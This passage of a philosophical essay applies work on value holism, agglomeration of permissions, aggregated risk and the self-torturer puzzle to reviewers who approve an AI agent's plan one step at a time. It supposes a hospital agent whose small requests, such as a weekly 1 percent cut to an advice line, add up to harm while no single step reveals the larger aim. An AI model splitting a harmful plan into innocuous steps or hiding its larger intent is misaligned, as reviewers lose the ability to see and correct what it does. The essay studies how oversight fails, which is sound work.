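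Another objection is that some reasons never vary. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, separates a weak holism, which allows for invariant reasons, from a strong holism, which does not. Crisp finds it hard to deny that if an act causes suffering to a non-rational being, such as an animal, that always counts against it. The restriction to non-rational beings excludes one of Dancy's cases, in which Satan feels pain at every right action and Dancy denies that this is any reason against acting rightly. Crisp also complains that Dancy's examples are about reasons that rest on more basic ones, which could stay fixed even if the reasons resting on them vary.

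The weak version is a respectable position. Cullity (2018), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, describes a view on which some considerations vary in whether they count for or against an act while others never do, and points out that its defenders cannot appeal to holism about all reasons. Dancy also allows in the encyclopedia that a few reasons may be invariant, and insists only that morality does not depend on a supply of them. This position is much weaker than the claim that any consideration can count either way, and someone who has to make decisions would still need a list of which considerations vary and which do not.

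### Two ways to reach one total

Moore and Dancy describe John's pleasure very differently, but the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that their accounts can always agree about the overall value of a state of affairs. A case from Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, shows how. A is pleased because he believes that B admires him. Most people think this pleasure is worth more if B really does admire A than if B is indifferent to him or loathes him. Fletcher gives the totals below and the fixed values of the parts on Moore's account, and the remaining values follow by subtraction.

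| B's real attitude | Total | Moore: pleasure + attitude + value as a whole | Conditional value: pleasure + attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admires A | +20 | 5 + 5 + 10 | 15 + 5 |
| Is indifferent to A | +3 | 5 + 0 − 2 | 3 + 0 |
| Loathes A | −10 | 5 − 5 − 10 | −5 − 5 |

In the last column the pleasure has absorbed Moore's extra entry. One can always do this, by adding the extra entry to the value of some part, and one can always reverse it, by subtracting each part's usual value from its value in the setting and entering the difference separately. Hurka still thinks that one account may express a particular moral view better than the other. (Dancy's own position is not quite the one in the table. As Fletcher explains, Dancy also thinks that a part may contribute less to a whole than the value it has there.)

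In the last column, the value of the pleasure changes to account for the difference, but the total would also be −10 if the pleasure stayed at +5 and the value of B's loathing fell to −15. We therefore need a reason to change one value rather than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* raises this question about Dancy's account of malicious pleasure. Perhaps the pleasure is bad because it is pleasure in pain, but perhaps the pain is worse because somebody enjoyed it. Moore does not have to choose, because he assigns the badness to the two together.

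Brown, who later argued that additivity rules out very little, sides with Moore in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), partly for reasons of economy. If values vary, a pleasure has one value considered by itself and further values considered as part of different situations. Brown thinks the further values are redundant, since the value of each thing taken as a whole is all anyone needs. Brown also argues that fixed values preserve a necessary connection between values and reasons, which Dancy accepts. Dancy had used a link between values and reasons to support the opposite conclusion, so the link alone is unlikely to settle the matter.

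Fletcher replies that Moore's view is really no simpler than Dancy's. If Moore's followers say only that A's pleasure is worth +5 whatever B feels, they contradict the original judgment that the pleasure is better in one case than in the other. To respect that judgment, they have to evaluate new objects: the pleasure together with admiration, the pleasure together with indifference, and the pleasure together with loathing. Moore then needs three objects with one value each, where Dancy needs one object with three values. Fletcher thinks Dancy's view is at least as good on this point and may be better, because Moore's followers are no longer evaluating the pleasure itself. When we find out that a punished man was innocent, we seem to think worse of the punishment, not of some larger thing that includes it.

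Fletcher is surely right about the counting. Three situations that differ in value call for three judgments, no matter where we record them. The claim about changing the subject is harder to accept, because ordinary judgments are rarely that precise. Someone who thinks it is a pity that A is so pleased, given what B really feels, has probably never considered whether the pleasure itself is worse or only the situation is.

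### Descriptions too thin to have a value

Zimmerman rejects the assumption, made by almost everyone in this debate, that John's being pleased must have some value. In Zimmerman's terms, the state of John's being pleased is part of the state of his being pleased at Mary's pain, because he is in the first state by being in the second. But the words "John is pleased" fit innocent pleasure as well as malicious pleasure. Someone who considers the state only under that description has no grounds to welcome it, regret it or be indifferent to it. Zimmerman concludes that the state is not good, bad or neutral. It has no final value at all, not even a value of zero, and Zimmerman calls such states "evaluatively inadequate".

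If that is right, John's case is no longer an organic unity. His pleasure at Mary's pain is worth −10 and has no component worth +5, so one does not have to believe that any part of his gloating is worth celebrating. Zimmerman thinks this matches how people respond, since they disapprove of John without also approving a little of his enjoyment.

The idea applies beyond malice. On a simple form of hedonism, only pleasure is good, and its value is its duration multiplied by its intensity. A pleasure of duration 10 and intensity 5 is worth 50. If a description doesn't specify duration or intensity, the pleasure's value can't be calculated, so the description should count as inadequate even on this theory. Once both are specified, adding that the pleasure is at Mary's pain would be superfluous on this theory, because the value is already fixed.

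Superfluous detail can lead to double counting. If John's being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10, then presumably so is his being pleased at her pain while sitting, and so is his being pleased at her pain while sitting and smoking a cigar. The last state contains the other two as parts, so adding up the values of those parts gives −20 instead of −10. Zimmerman avoids this by adding up only *basic* values. A state has basic value if it has value and none of its parts does. John's pleasure at Mary's pain has basic value, but the versions that add sitting or smoking do not.

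One of Lemos's objections is that Zimmerman cheats by thinking about innocent and malicious pleasure when the task was to consider being pleased as such. Zimmerman answers that the comparison keeps us from confusing being pleased with being *just* pleased, that is, having a pleasure that is neutral both in how appropriate it is and in whether the person deserves it. Being just pleased may well be good, but John is not in that state, because his pleasure is inappropriate, so his gloating does not include its value. This answer is strong, and it may explain why the +5 looked so plausible.

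Lemos also objects that John's being pleased is surely preferable to Jane's being in pain, so both must have some value after all. Zimmerman, still assuming simple hedonism, replies that we should direct the preference at the fuller states, which include the actual duration and intensity of the pleasure or pain. Another objection is that Mary's pain may have no exact intensity, especially if John only imagines it, and then no exact number can represent the value of his pleasure in it. Zimmerman suggests using ranges of numbers, which can still be added, and if necessary falls back on the looser claim that the value of a whole is in proportion to the basic values of its parts.

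Compassion is a harder case for Zimmerman. Suppose Jane is pained at Mary's pain, and suppose, as many philosophers do, that this is good. Jane's pain can have a definite length and intensity, so one cannot object that it is too thinly described, and Zimmerman is prepared to grant that it is bad. So a good whole has a bad part. Zimmerman responds by identifying another part, Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion, whose value makes up for the pain. He has no argument that the values balance, but he knows of no good reason to deny it. Schwarz also proposed looking for a missing component, and that proposal is just as hard to refute here.

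It is also unclear how much a description must include. If B's real attitude matters to the value of A's pleasure, then "A is pleased because he believes that B admires him" is still inadequate, because it omits whether B does admire him. Each convincing example of context changing a value implies that the smallest thing that has a value must include a bit more. Zimmerman says that, at the extreme, only the entire actual world would have final value. Zimmerman strongly suspects that the truth lies somewhere short of that, but does not try to say where.

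### Does it matter to someone who sees only steps?

Zimmerman argues that organic unities are at least less certain than Moore thought, but he admits some doubt about whether the dispute matters. Both sides usually make the same judgments about the wholes. Everyone in the debate agrees that malicious pleasure is bad, for example, and the practical consequences depend on that judgment. Rejecting Moore's principle would not make values easy to calculate either, because nobody can list the states with basic value and measure them with any precision.

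Lemos disagrees on theoretical grounds. Some philosophers argue that if a life cannot be very good without a certain good, then that good must be the only one. Lemos can use the notion of defeat to answer that the other goods are real but lose their value when the indispensable one is missing. The principle therefore has some use in the theory of value, though hardly any in daily decisions.

Zimmerman's doubt applies to whole-plan review. If a reviewer reads the entire waiting-list plan and sees that it is bad to congratulate staff on a list that shrank because ill people could not reply, it makes no difference how a philosopher would divide up the badness. But in step approval, nobody judges the whole plan. None of these philosophers discusses the oversight of plans, so what their views mean for a step reviewer has to be inferred.

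Moore recommended finding out what has value in itself by considering how good each thing would be if it existed alone. A step reviewer is in effect applying this test, which on Moore's account gives the right value for every part. The reviewer can therefore judge the thank-you message correctly, as a small good, and every earlier step correctly too, and still never record the badness of the combination, because no single step has it. Better judgment about steps would not help, because the form also needs a box for the combination. Only somebody who knows about both the message and the patients can fill it in.

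If Dancy is right, the same test can give the wrong value for the part. The message is a small good when the list is shorter because patients recovered, but not when it is shorter because they could not reply. A reviewer who counts it as good in the second case has misjudged the step itself, perhaps by carrying over a verdict from last month's plan, in which an identical message was fine. Holism about reasons has the same consequence for steps that matter only as means. Low evening use is usually a reason to close the phone line, but it may not be one while patients are waiting to answer a letter, because past use is then a poor guide to who needs the line.

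These two diagnoses call for different repairs. If Dancy is right, it may be enough to show the reviewer what has already happened and keep asking whether the current step is acceptable. If Moore is right, even a reviewer who knows everything will leave out the value that belongs only to the whole when answering that question. The reviewer must instead be asked what the step would add to the steps already taken. Sensible instructions could include that question anyway, and the dispute between Moore and Dancy would then not matter to the reviewer, much as Hurka's argument suggests.

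Dancy's account has a problem that Moore's does not. If any fact might turn out to disable any reason, the reviewer never knows when it is safe to stop looking. Chappell (2005), in a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, argues that people with limited time need points at which they refuse to consider anything more, as when they reject an act because it would be murder. Crisp's invariant reasons do not supply such points by themselves, because a fact that always counts against a step does not always count enough to refuse it. The pain of a vaccination counts against vaccinating a dog, for example, but is not enough reason to refuse. To know when to stop, a reviewer also needs rules about what to refuse, like the ban on deleting patients' records.

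Zimmerman's view has the most awkward consequence for an approval form that allows only yes or no. "Send the staff a message about the waiting list" may be like "John is pleased", a description that fits both good and bad acts and so has no value itself, good or bad. Zimmerman's claim is about final value, but it extends easily to requests for approval. The right answer to some requests would be "cannot say yet", because a reviewer could understand every word and still have nothing to evaluate. A reviewer who has to answer yes or no will probably imagine the ordinary innocent case and approve that, which is the same mistake as reading "pleased" as "just pleased".

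With a third box, the reviewer could send the request back for more detail. The agent might then write: "Thank the staff for a list that is 400 shorter, of whom 150 lost their places without being able to reply." Anyone could refuse this without a theory of value. But the agent has had to include the results of steps 3 and 4 in its description of step 6. If every step needs such a description, the reviewer is no longer judging the plan piece by piece.

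## The view that separate permissions do not make a joint permission

Moore and Dancy disagreed about value, but a reviewer who approves a step does not have to say how good it is. The reviewer gives permission, and an agent with permission for each step will normally go on to take them all. This relies on agglomeration. With P for "it is permissible that", the inference is:

P(A) and P(B), therefore P(A and B)

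### Why permissions do not combine

The hospital promised contact outside office hours, so it may close the evening line or the Saturday desk but not both. The two separate permissions therefore do not make a joint one. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, credits a referee with a similar case, in which two harmless acts together break a promise that neither would break alone. According to the referee, doing two permissible things can amount to doing a third, more complex thing that is not permissible. In the hospital's case, the third thing is leaving patients with nobody to call outside office hours.

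Agglomeration can also fail because of physical harm. Bales and Benn (2020), in *Supererogation and sequence*, mention two medicines that each cure a disease but together kill the patient. A doctor may give either one, but not both.

These failures make sense if an act is permissible when at least one acceptable course of action includes it. Some acceptable courses include closing the evening line, and others include closing the Saturday desk, but none includes both. An act is obligatory, however, only if every acceptable course includes it. So if keeping records safe and answering urgent letters are each obligatory, every acceptable course includes both. That is why philosophers more often defend agglomeration for obligations than for permissions.

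Even for obligations it has critics. Someone who has promised to be in two places at noon seems to have two obligations, but can hardly have an obligation to do the impossible. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, gives a different counterexample. If one more second of great pain would spare a hundred people an hour of it, you ought to accept the extra second. But morality does not require you to suffer for decades to spare any number of people an hour each, and enough extra seconds add up to decades. (Wu equates 20,000 seconds with about five and a half decades, when it is about five and a half hours. The example needs roughly 1.7 billion choices, but the argument is unaffected.)

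One could reply that the obligation lapses once you have suffered enough. On views of this sort, what people have already done, or will do, limits how much they must do for others. Forcehimes and Semrau (2019) examine several recent proposals in *Beneficence* and argue that all of them fail. The dispute matters less for step approval, because a reviewer who clicks "yes" allows the agent to act but does not oblige it to.

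### Two hundred small risks

Accumulated risk can be high even when every step is well within the reviewer's limit. Suppose that a plan has 200 steps, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of serious harm, and that the reviewer refuses only steps with a risk above 1 percent. All 200 pass, and the chance of at least one serious harm is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

That is 18 percent, in a plan whose every step was ten times safer than the limit required.

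The reviewer can't solve this by refusing all risk. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar points out that it would be absurd to give a tiny chance of killing someone as much weight as a certainty of doing so, since it is permissible to drive to the shop for popcorn. But if enough people make enough of these trips, one of the drivers will eventually kill someone on the way to buy popcorn.

The 18 percent also depends on the risks being independent. The table keeps the risk of each step at 0.1 percent and changes only how the risks are related.

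| How the 200 risks are related | Chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| At most one step can go wrong | 20% | 0.2 |
| Independent | 18% | 0.2 |
| Ten batches of 20, each failing as a whole | 1% | 0.2 |
| All 200 fail together or not at all | 0.1% | 0.2 |

The last row might describe an agent that sends 200 letters from one address book, where the only danger is that the address book is corrupt. The chance of any harm is 0.1 percent, but if harm occurs, 200 patients' letters go to strangers. Correlation of this kind makes harm less likely but larger, without changing the average number of harms. This is an improvement only if 200 errors at once are less than 200 times as bad as one.

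Sometimes one step makes the next more dangerous. *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013) describes a small lifeboat that would spare children a long, miserable trip on a safer one. With one child aboard, it has a one in 100 million chance of sinking, and each further child doubles the chance. If the highest acceptable risk for a quicker trip is one in 30 million, two children may board but a third may not, because the third would raise the risk to one in 25 million. A reviewer who didn't know how many children were already aboard couldn't tell the third request from the first two.

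### A life against many headaches

Dougherty's main argument is about independent risks, and is meant to show that two widely held principles are inconsistent. The first, which Dougherty calls *Many-Few*, is that you may not give small benefits to many people rather than save someone else's life. If you have enough fuel to reach only one of two islands, you should save Jones's life on one rather than cure a billion headaches on the other. The second, *Risk Tolerance*, is that you may expose someone to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit. People do this when they drive a friend to the airport to spare them the subway, or serve a guest raw fish.

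Suppose that someone has swallowed a poison that causes a headache and then death. A reliable antidote is certain to save the person but does nothing for the headache. A chancy antidote cures the headache as well, but has a one in a billion chance of doing nothing at all. Risk Tolerance allows you to bring the chancy one. The next day another person is in the same position, and then another. In outline, Dougherty argues:

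1. You may bring the chancy antidote once.
2. If you may bring it once, you may bring it to any sequence of people in the same position.
3. If the sequence is long enough, it is nearly certain that one person in every billion will die and the rest will be cured of their headaches.
4. So you may make that result nearly certain.
5. If it is wrong to bring about a result, it is wrong to make it nearly certain.
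6. So you may cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save one life.

The conclusion contradicts Many-Few. After a billion deliveries, the chance of at least one death is only about 63 percent, but Dougherty can make the sequence as long as the argument requires. The philosopher Alastair Norcross had used a similar repetition in 1998 to argue that enough headaches are worse than a death. Norcross ranks outcomes from better to worse, and many of his opponents reject such rankings. Dougherty uses only claims about what one may do, and does not say which principle to give up.

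One could keep both principles by saying that the chancy antidote is in each person's interest at the time, whereas leaving Jones to die is never in Jones's interest. Dougherty replies with a roulette wheel that delivers antidotes at random to a billion poisoned people. You can load it with a billion vials that save lives but don't cure headaches, or with a billion minus one vials that do both. Everyone's prospects may be better with the second load, since each person has only a one in a billion chance of getting no vial. Yet it seems wrong to choose it, because somebody is certain to get none.

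Another natural response is to reject premise 2. Derek Parfit held that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when we will take it very many times. Dougherty thinks this view is mistaken about independent risks. Suppose you leave home on Tuesday and wonder whether you left the gas on. Whether you may carry on without checking depends on the danger and inconvenience that day, not on how often you took the same chance last month. If the total convenience is not worth the total risk, then no single convenience was worth its risk either.

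Kirkpatrick replies that premise 2 is ambiguous. Let Aᵢ stand for "you bring the chancy antidote to person i". The premise could mean either of these:

Narrow: for every i, if P(Aᵢ), then P(A₁) and P(A₂) and … and P(Aₙ)

Wide: for every i, if P(Aᵢ), then P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ)

The narrow reading is plausible because everyone in the sequence is in the same position, but it gives only a separate permission for each delivery. Step 4 is about what happens if you make all of them, so the argument needs the wide reading, which assumes agglomeration. In Kirkpatrick's example, firing a gun at someone carries a one in four chance of serious harm. Firing at two people raises the chance of seriously harming at least one of them to 44 percent.

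Dougherty defends premise 2 with the principle that, when a risky act affects only one person, its permissibility depends only on its effects on that person. This supports the narrow reading. It does not support the wide one, because the series as a whole affects a great many people. Kirkpatrick therefore seems right that the argument does not go through as it stands. The gas example still causes trouble, though. The last delivery is exactly as safe as the first, so anyone who forbids the series but permits each delivery can't say which one to leave out. (Some philosophers conclude that a particular step must be wrong after all, and the same puzzle arises when each step's effect is too small for anyone to notice.)

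### One choice or many

According to partial aggregation, a popular compromise about how much numbers matter, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death, but no number of migraines can. In a related argument, Joe Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no such view can deal adequately with risk, and that the only plausible response is to let benefits of every size add up.

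Wu restates the argument with a long corridor that has the same enormous number of rooms on each side. As you walk along it, you pass buttons that each cure the headache of a person on your left and give a person on your right one ticket in a lottery. There are as many tickets as buttons, and when you reach the end, whoever holds the winning ticket dies. Pressing one button seems no worse than driving to buy someone an aspirin. But if you press them all, every ticket has a holder, so someone is certain to die. Partial aggregation appears to allow each press but forbid pressing them all.

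Wu replies that this treats three questions as one: what you should do at a particular button, which sequence of presses you should carry out, and which final outcome is most worth choosing. Answering one does not settle the others without a further principle. With agglomeration, you could infer from the permissibility of each press that the whole sequence is permissible. You would then need another principle to infer that you may also choose the sequence's outcome directly.

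Repetition can cause the same trouble even when there is no risk. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012), a blog post, quotes Parfit on the claim that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of people an extra minute each. It explains that repeating this choice would leave everyone worse off. Suppose a community of a million people faces the choice once for each member. Always picking the year gives everyone one extra year, while always picking the minutes gives everyone a million extra minutes, which is nearly two years.

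Wu describes a case in which nobody benefits twice. Suppose, as a partial aggregationist might, that saving 20 arms outweighs saving one life and saving 20 fingers outweighs saving one arm, but saving any number of fingers never outweighs saving a life. On each of three days, you can save only one of two groups, and all the groups are on different islands.

| Day | You can save | Or you can save | Better choice that day |
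|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

If you make the worse choice each day, you save twice as many lives, arms and fingers in total as the one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers you save by making the better choice each day. Anyone choosing directly between the two totals would take the larger one.

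Horton blames partial aggregation for this. Wu answers that other views the critics probably accept have the same problem. Suppose you have no preference between coffee and tea, and adding a dollar to either would not change that. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee plus a dollar, and on Tuesday you may choose coffee over tea plus a dollar. If you do both, you end up with one coffee and one tea, when the opposite choices would have given you the same drinks and two dollars.

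Wu traces the conflict to two ways of choosing over time. On what Wu calls the Immediate Perspective, you compare the effects of your current options, including their effects on your later options. On the Planning Perspective, you compare the outcomes of all the sequences of choices open to you and choose one with the best outcome. Horton's principles require both perspectives to govern the same choice, but Wu sees no reason to expect that they would.

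Horton objects to each perspective. Suppose that on Monday you could also settle all three days at once. The Immediate Perspective would then require you to take the larger total, although it forbids you to reach that total one day at a time. Now suppose that your heart is weak and you may not live until Tuesday. The Planning Perspective requires you to save the 40 arms on Monday if you will die that night, and the two lives if you will survive, although your health makes no difference to anyone on Monday's islands. Wu finds both objections forceful but notes that each relies on the thinking behind the other perspective, so partial aggregationists can answer by consistently adopting one perspective.

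This is a fair defence, but it doesn't settle which perspective an overseer should choose, and an overseer has to choose one. Step approval follows the Immediate Perspective, and whole-plan review follows the Planning Perspective. In a practical counterpart to the weak heart case, a user may cancel an agent's work on Monday evening. A reviewer who approved Monday's worse choice because later steps would make up for it would then have approved a plain mistake. Horton's full aggregation avoids the conflict in the islands case, where no choice changes the effects of another. It would not solve the problem for step approval in the waiting list case, where closing the phone line changes the deadline's effect.

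### What an agent leaves undone

A series of permissible omissions can also be objectionable. Bales and Benn discuss supererogatory acts, which are good to do but go beyond duty. In one example, Sara gives birthday presents to 99 of her 100 colleagues and nothing to the last. She has no duty to give any colleague a present, but something is wrong with leaving out just one of them. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, always does his duty but never more. Each refusal to do more seems permissible, but a lifetime of them does not seem all right.

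These cases are puzzling if one accepts what Bales and Benn call Harmony, the principle that a sequence is morally problematic only if at least one act in it is. One can keep Harmony by finding fault with some of Scrooge's refusals. Perhaps he has a duty to help people at some point but may choose when. If he knows that he will have exactly ten chances to give and has refused nine times, he must give on the tenth. If he doesn't know how many chances remain, each refusal raises the risk that he will die without having helped anyone, and eventually the risk is too high for him to refuse again.

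Bales and Benn take this option seriously but prefer to reject Harmony and accept moral rules about sequences of acts as well as rules about single acts. One of their reasons is the case of Kwame, who may give each of his twin daughters any amount of pocket money up to £10. He gives one £1 and the other £10. He could fix this by raising one payment or lowering the other, so it seems arbitrary to call either payment the wrong one. This case is more convincing than Scrooge's. A critic could blame whichever payment came later, because it created the inequality, but not if Kwame pays both girls at the same moment.

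Omissions are a particular problem for step approval because agents ask permission for what they do. Suppose the hospital's agent may phone patients before removing them from the list, though no rule requires it. If it phones 99 patients and skips the hundredth, the reviewer receives 99 harmless requests to make a call and no request to skip anyone. Someone would have to compare the calls with the patient list to notice the omission.

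### A budget for the whole plan

An overseer who rejects agglomeration can still review steps one at a time, as long as something keeps track of what they add up to. One method is to limit the risk of the whole plan and count each step's risk toward that limit. If the limit is 1 percent and each step has a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm, the agent can take ten steps but not an eleventh. To finish all 200, it would have to bring the average risk down to 0.005 percent per step.

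The sum of the steps' risks is never lower than the true chance of at least one harm, however the risks are correlated. For given individual risks, the true chance is highest when at most one step can go wrong, and it then equals the sum. The risk counted for each step must reflect the situation when the agent takes it, so the third child in the lifeboat adds more risk than the first. The method can also be far too strict. If all 200 letters depend on one address book, the true chance of harm is 0.1 percent, but the budget runs out after ten letters. An overseer who knew about the address book could count its risk once, but would then need a separate limit on how much harm a single failure can do.

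An overseer can refuse the eleventh step in the gas example under a policy for the whole plan, without claiming that this step is worse than the others. This is a possible answer to the objection that refusing the step because of risks the agent has already taken seems unreasonable, since it is no more dangerous than the first. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post about how much weight to give to tiny probabilities, applies similar reasoning to seat belts. The lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about one in 100, and the post treats wearing a seat belt on one drive as part of a general commitment to reducing that total risk.

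This view is hard to apply because the overseer must know so much beforehand. Someone has to estimate the risk of each step, and people are bad at this. Dougherty admits that thinking about a one in a billion risk feels suspiciously like thinking about no risk. Records help with common steps, since 10,000 past steps with a 0.1 percent risk each should include about ten failures, but they are little help with a step that no agent has taken before. The overseer also needs a common measure for different harms, so that a leaked record and a missed appointment can count toward the same limit on total risk.

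The overseer also needs a clear rule for where one plan ends and the next begins. If the budget resets with every task, 200 independent tasks that each use their full 1 percent will together have an 87 percent chance of causing serious harm, so the same problem arises between plans as between steps. A budget can also run out at a bad moment, for instance after the agent has switched off the old booking system but before it has started the new one. To prevent that, the overseer has to see enough of the plan at the start to reserve some of the budget for steps that must follow.

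### Approving some steps together

A budget would not prevent the agent from closing both the evening line and the Saturday desk. Closing either one carries no risk of breaking the promise while the other stays open, so a reviewer who approves one closure would deduct nothing from the budget. A rule that certain pairs of steps need joint approval would work better. The reviewer can approve either closure by itself, but if the agent later asks for the other, the reviewer has to consider the two together. Pharmacists similarly check a new prescription against the medicines a patient already takes.

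This requires the overseer to have a record of earlier steps, which is easy to keep, and a list of dangerous combinations, which is harder to draw up. A plan of 200 steps has 19,900 pairs, so the list has to describe kinds of action. A sensible entry would pair "setting a deadline for replies" with "closing a way to reply". That entry would have stopped the waiting-list plan on Tuesday, but somebody has to think of it first or learn it from an earlier accident. The overseer must also know what the hospital has promised.

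Checking permissions in pairs is not always enough. If the hospital also answered messages at weekends, it could close any two of the three services and still keep its promise, but it could not close all three. The overseer would do better to write the rule as "keep at least one service open outside office hours" and check it before every closure.

Approving steps in pairs does not replace a risk budget either. In the plan with 200 independent risks, any two steps together have about a 0.2 percent chance of causing serious harm. A reviewer with a limit of 1 percent per pair would approve all 19,900 pairs, yet the whole plan would have an 18 percent chance of causing serious harm.

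## The view that a series of trivial steps can end badly with no wrong step

Joint approval helps when someone can name the steps that do harm together. In some plans nobody can name them, because every step, and every pair or triple of steps, changes too little for anyone to mind. Such a plan can still end in a state nobody would have chosen.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a medical device that passes electric current through the body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises too little between adjacent settings for the wearer to feel the difference. A man Quinn calls the self-torturer agrees to wear it. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or advance it by one setting, and he gets $10,000 for each advance. He may never turn it back. Before each decision he can try out any of the settings and compare them.

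Suppose the dial is at 400. Setting 401 feels the same and would make him $10,000 richer, and he cares only about pain and money, so he prefers 401. The same reasoning applies at every other setting, including 999. If he follows it every week, then after about 19 years he will have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. His preferences run in a circle:

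1 over 0, 2 over 1, 3 over 2, …, 1,000 over 999, but 0 over 1,000

The standard theory of rational choice rules this out because it requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. But the self-torturer's preferences look ordinary. Most people would accept a large sum for a change they can't feel, and most would refuse any sum for lasting agony. According to *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, most people resemble him in one way or another, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance.

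The self-torturer's case differs from accumulated risk because he knows exactly what each setting will bring, whereas a plan with 200 small risks may turn out harmless. A risk budget would not help him if he measured each advance against the setting before it, because he would enter a harm of zero a thousand times and the total would be zero.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the self-torturer with an amnesiac who faces the same choices. The amnesiac forgets each earlier step, thinks an injury is causing his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems reasonable at every step even though he ends up in agony, whereas someone who ends up there remembering everything does not seem reasonable. A reviewer who sees one request without its history is in the amnesiac's position. A reviewer who sees the history has the facts the amnesiac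 lacks, but still has to decide how to use them.

### One percent a week

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a hospital asks its agent to save money on a telephone advice line, which nurses staff for 100 hours a week. Every Monday the agent asks to cut the hours by 1 percent, and every Monday a reviewer agrees. After 50 cuts the line has

100 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60.5 hours

The line gets about 2,000 calls a week, and the number varies by 100 or so for no particular reason, so the reviewer can't tell from the figures what effect the latest cut had. The requests even get smaller, from an hour for the first to about 37 minutes for the fiftieth.

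Nobody decided that the hospital should lose two fifths of its advice line. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in cases like this, and their explanations suggest different instructions for the reviewer.

### Choosing a stopping point

Quinn advises the self-torturer to decide on a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though he will prefer to go one setting further when he gets there. Similarly, the hospital would set a minimum number of hours for the advice line before making the first cut.

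Anyone who gives this advice has to explain why he should keep to the plan. Suppose he planned to stop at 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there. He has more money than he planned, and he can't feel any difference in the pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is irrational about that. The philosopher Michael Bratman had answered that someone who abandons the plan at 25 should expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it, because he will have no better reason to keep to any later decision. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has an excellent reason to stop before 1,000, since the pain there is unbearable. They make the same objection to Duncan Macintosh's proposal that he pick a number at random within the safe range. Doing so gives him a particular place to stop but doesn't explain what is wrong with stopping one setting later.

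Their reply is persuasive about a single, perfectly rational person. A hospital is in a weaker position because different people may be on duty each Monday, and anyone who approves a cut below the planned minimum gives the next reviewer a precedent for approving another. Bratman's prediction seems quite likely to come true there, so the hospital has a practical reason to keep to its minimum even if an ideal reasoner would not need one.

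### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from projects that a person cannot complete at any definite moment. Someone writing a book has to write on many occasions, but no particular occasion is necessary. Suppose the writer puts down the newspaper one Sunday and goes back to work. Reading one more article would not have stopped the writer from finishing the book, but a writer who read on every time that was true would never finish it.

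Buying milk on the way home differs from a vague project because there is a last chance to do it. If there are seven shops on the route and you pass six without stopping, you have to stop at the seventh. A vague project has no last moment at which you have to act. It therefore requires you to do enough over the whole period, and permits you at each moment to work on it even when something else looks better. The self-torturer has two such projects, making a good amount of money and living a life relatively free of pain. He is rational if he stops somewhere that serves both acceptably. If he goes on to 1,000, his conduct as a whole is irrational, although no single turn of the dial was. They call this "top-down irrationality".

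Applied to the advice line, the account implies that an inspector could go through all 50 approvals, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still rightly blame the hospital for the result. It also implies that the reviewer must be allowed to refuse a cut without showing that this week's cut does any harm. Approval systems may not allow this. For example, if the reviewer has to state on a form what is wrong with the request, the reviewer will have no fault to list.

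The account requires the hospital to stop at an acceptable point but provides no method for finding one, and Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that such a method always exists. White (2017) finds both their view and the plan-based approach incomplete.

The projects may also not be vague at all. *Do we have Vague Projects? (2016)*, a blog post, argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded. On this view, less pain is always better, and aiming for some blurry level of "enough" would be odd. The same seems true of the advice line. The hospital wants more than a line that just counts as decent, since each further caller who gets through is a further good. If so, a cut that stops even one caller from getting through makes the line worse.

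### Describing what the agent is doing

Andreou (2023), in *Choosing Well*, observes that "big stuff is made of small stuff", so a person who always treats trivial effects as trivial can inch toward disaster. Her earlier article *The good, the bad, and the trivial* (2014) sets out the resulting puzzle. It seems that each move in a long series can be correctly judged permissible even though the series foreseeably leads to an unacceptable outcome and acceptable ones were available.

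Andreou thinks the paradox is only apparent, because it depends on how one divides up what a person is doing. Several descriptions of what someone is doing at a given moment may be true, and some of them refer to an action still in progress. A smoker who is lighting a cigarette may also be ruining their lungs. Serious damage is bound to follow if the larger action continues uninterrupted, so an accurate description of the present moment can connect it to harm that is far from trivial.

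The agent's request on the thirtieth Monday might therefore read "continue running down the advice line" instead of "remove 45 minutes". Whether this is accurate depends on the agent's plan. If the agent intends to cut 1 percent every week until someone stops it, it has been running down the line since the first Monday, and it should have told the first reviewer. If it works out each request separately from that week's budget, the larger description may become clear only after several months.

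Super (2024) argues in *Collective Doings in Progress and the Attribution Problem* that this approach may work for one person acting over time but has limited application to groups. A hospital's approvals can resemble either case. One reviewer who approves all 50 cuts can hardly deny having helped to run the line down. If 50 managers approve one cut each, each can truthfully say that they removed an hour at most.

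In *Choosing Well*, Andreou also uses judgments that place an option in a category, such as "good" or "terrible", without comparing it with another option. The self-torturer may prefer each setting to the one before, but he should not end up with a terrible outcome when good ones were available. In *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (2024), Tenenbaum questions whether such categories can support that conclusion in Quinn's case. The categories at least give a reviewer something to check besides last week's figures. But if "good" shades gradually into "poor", a reviewer who waits for the line to change category may not notice when it does.

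### The reply that some step makes a difference

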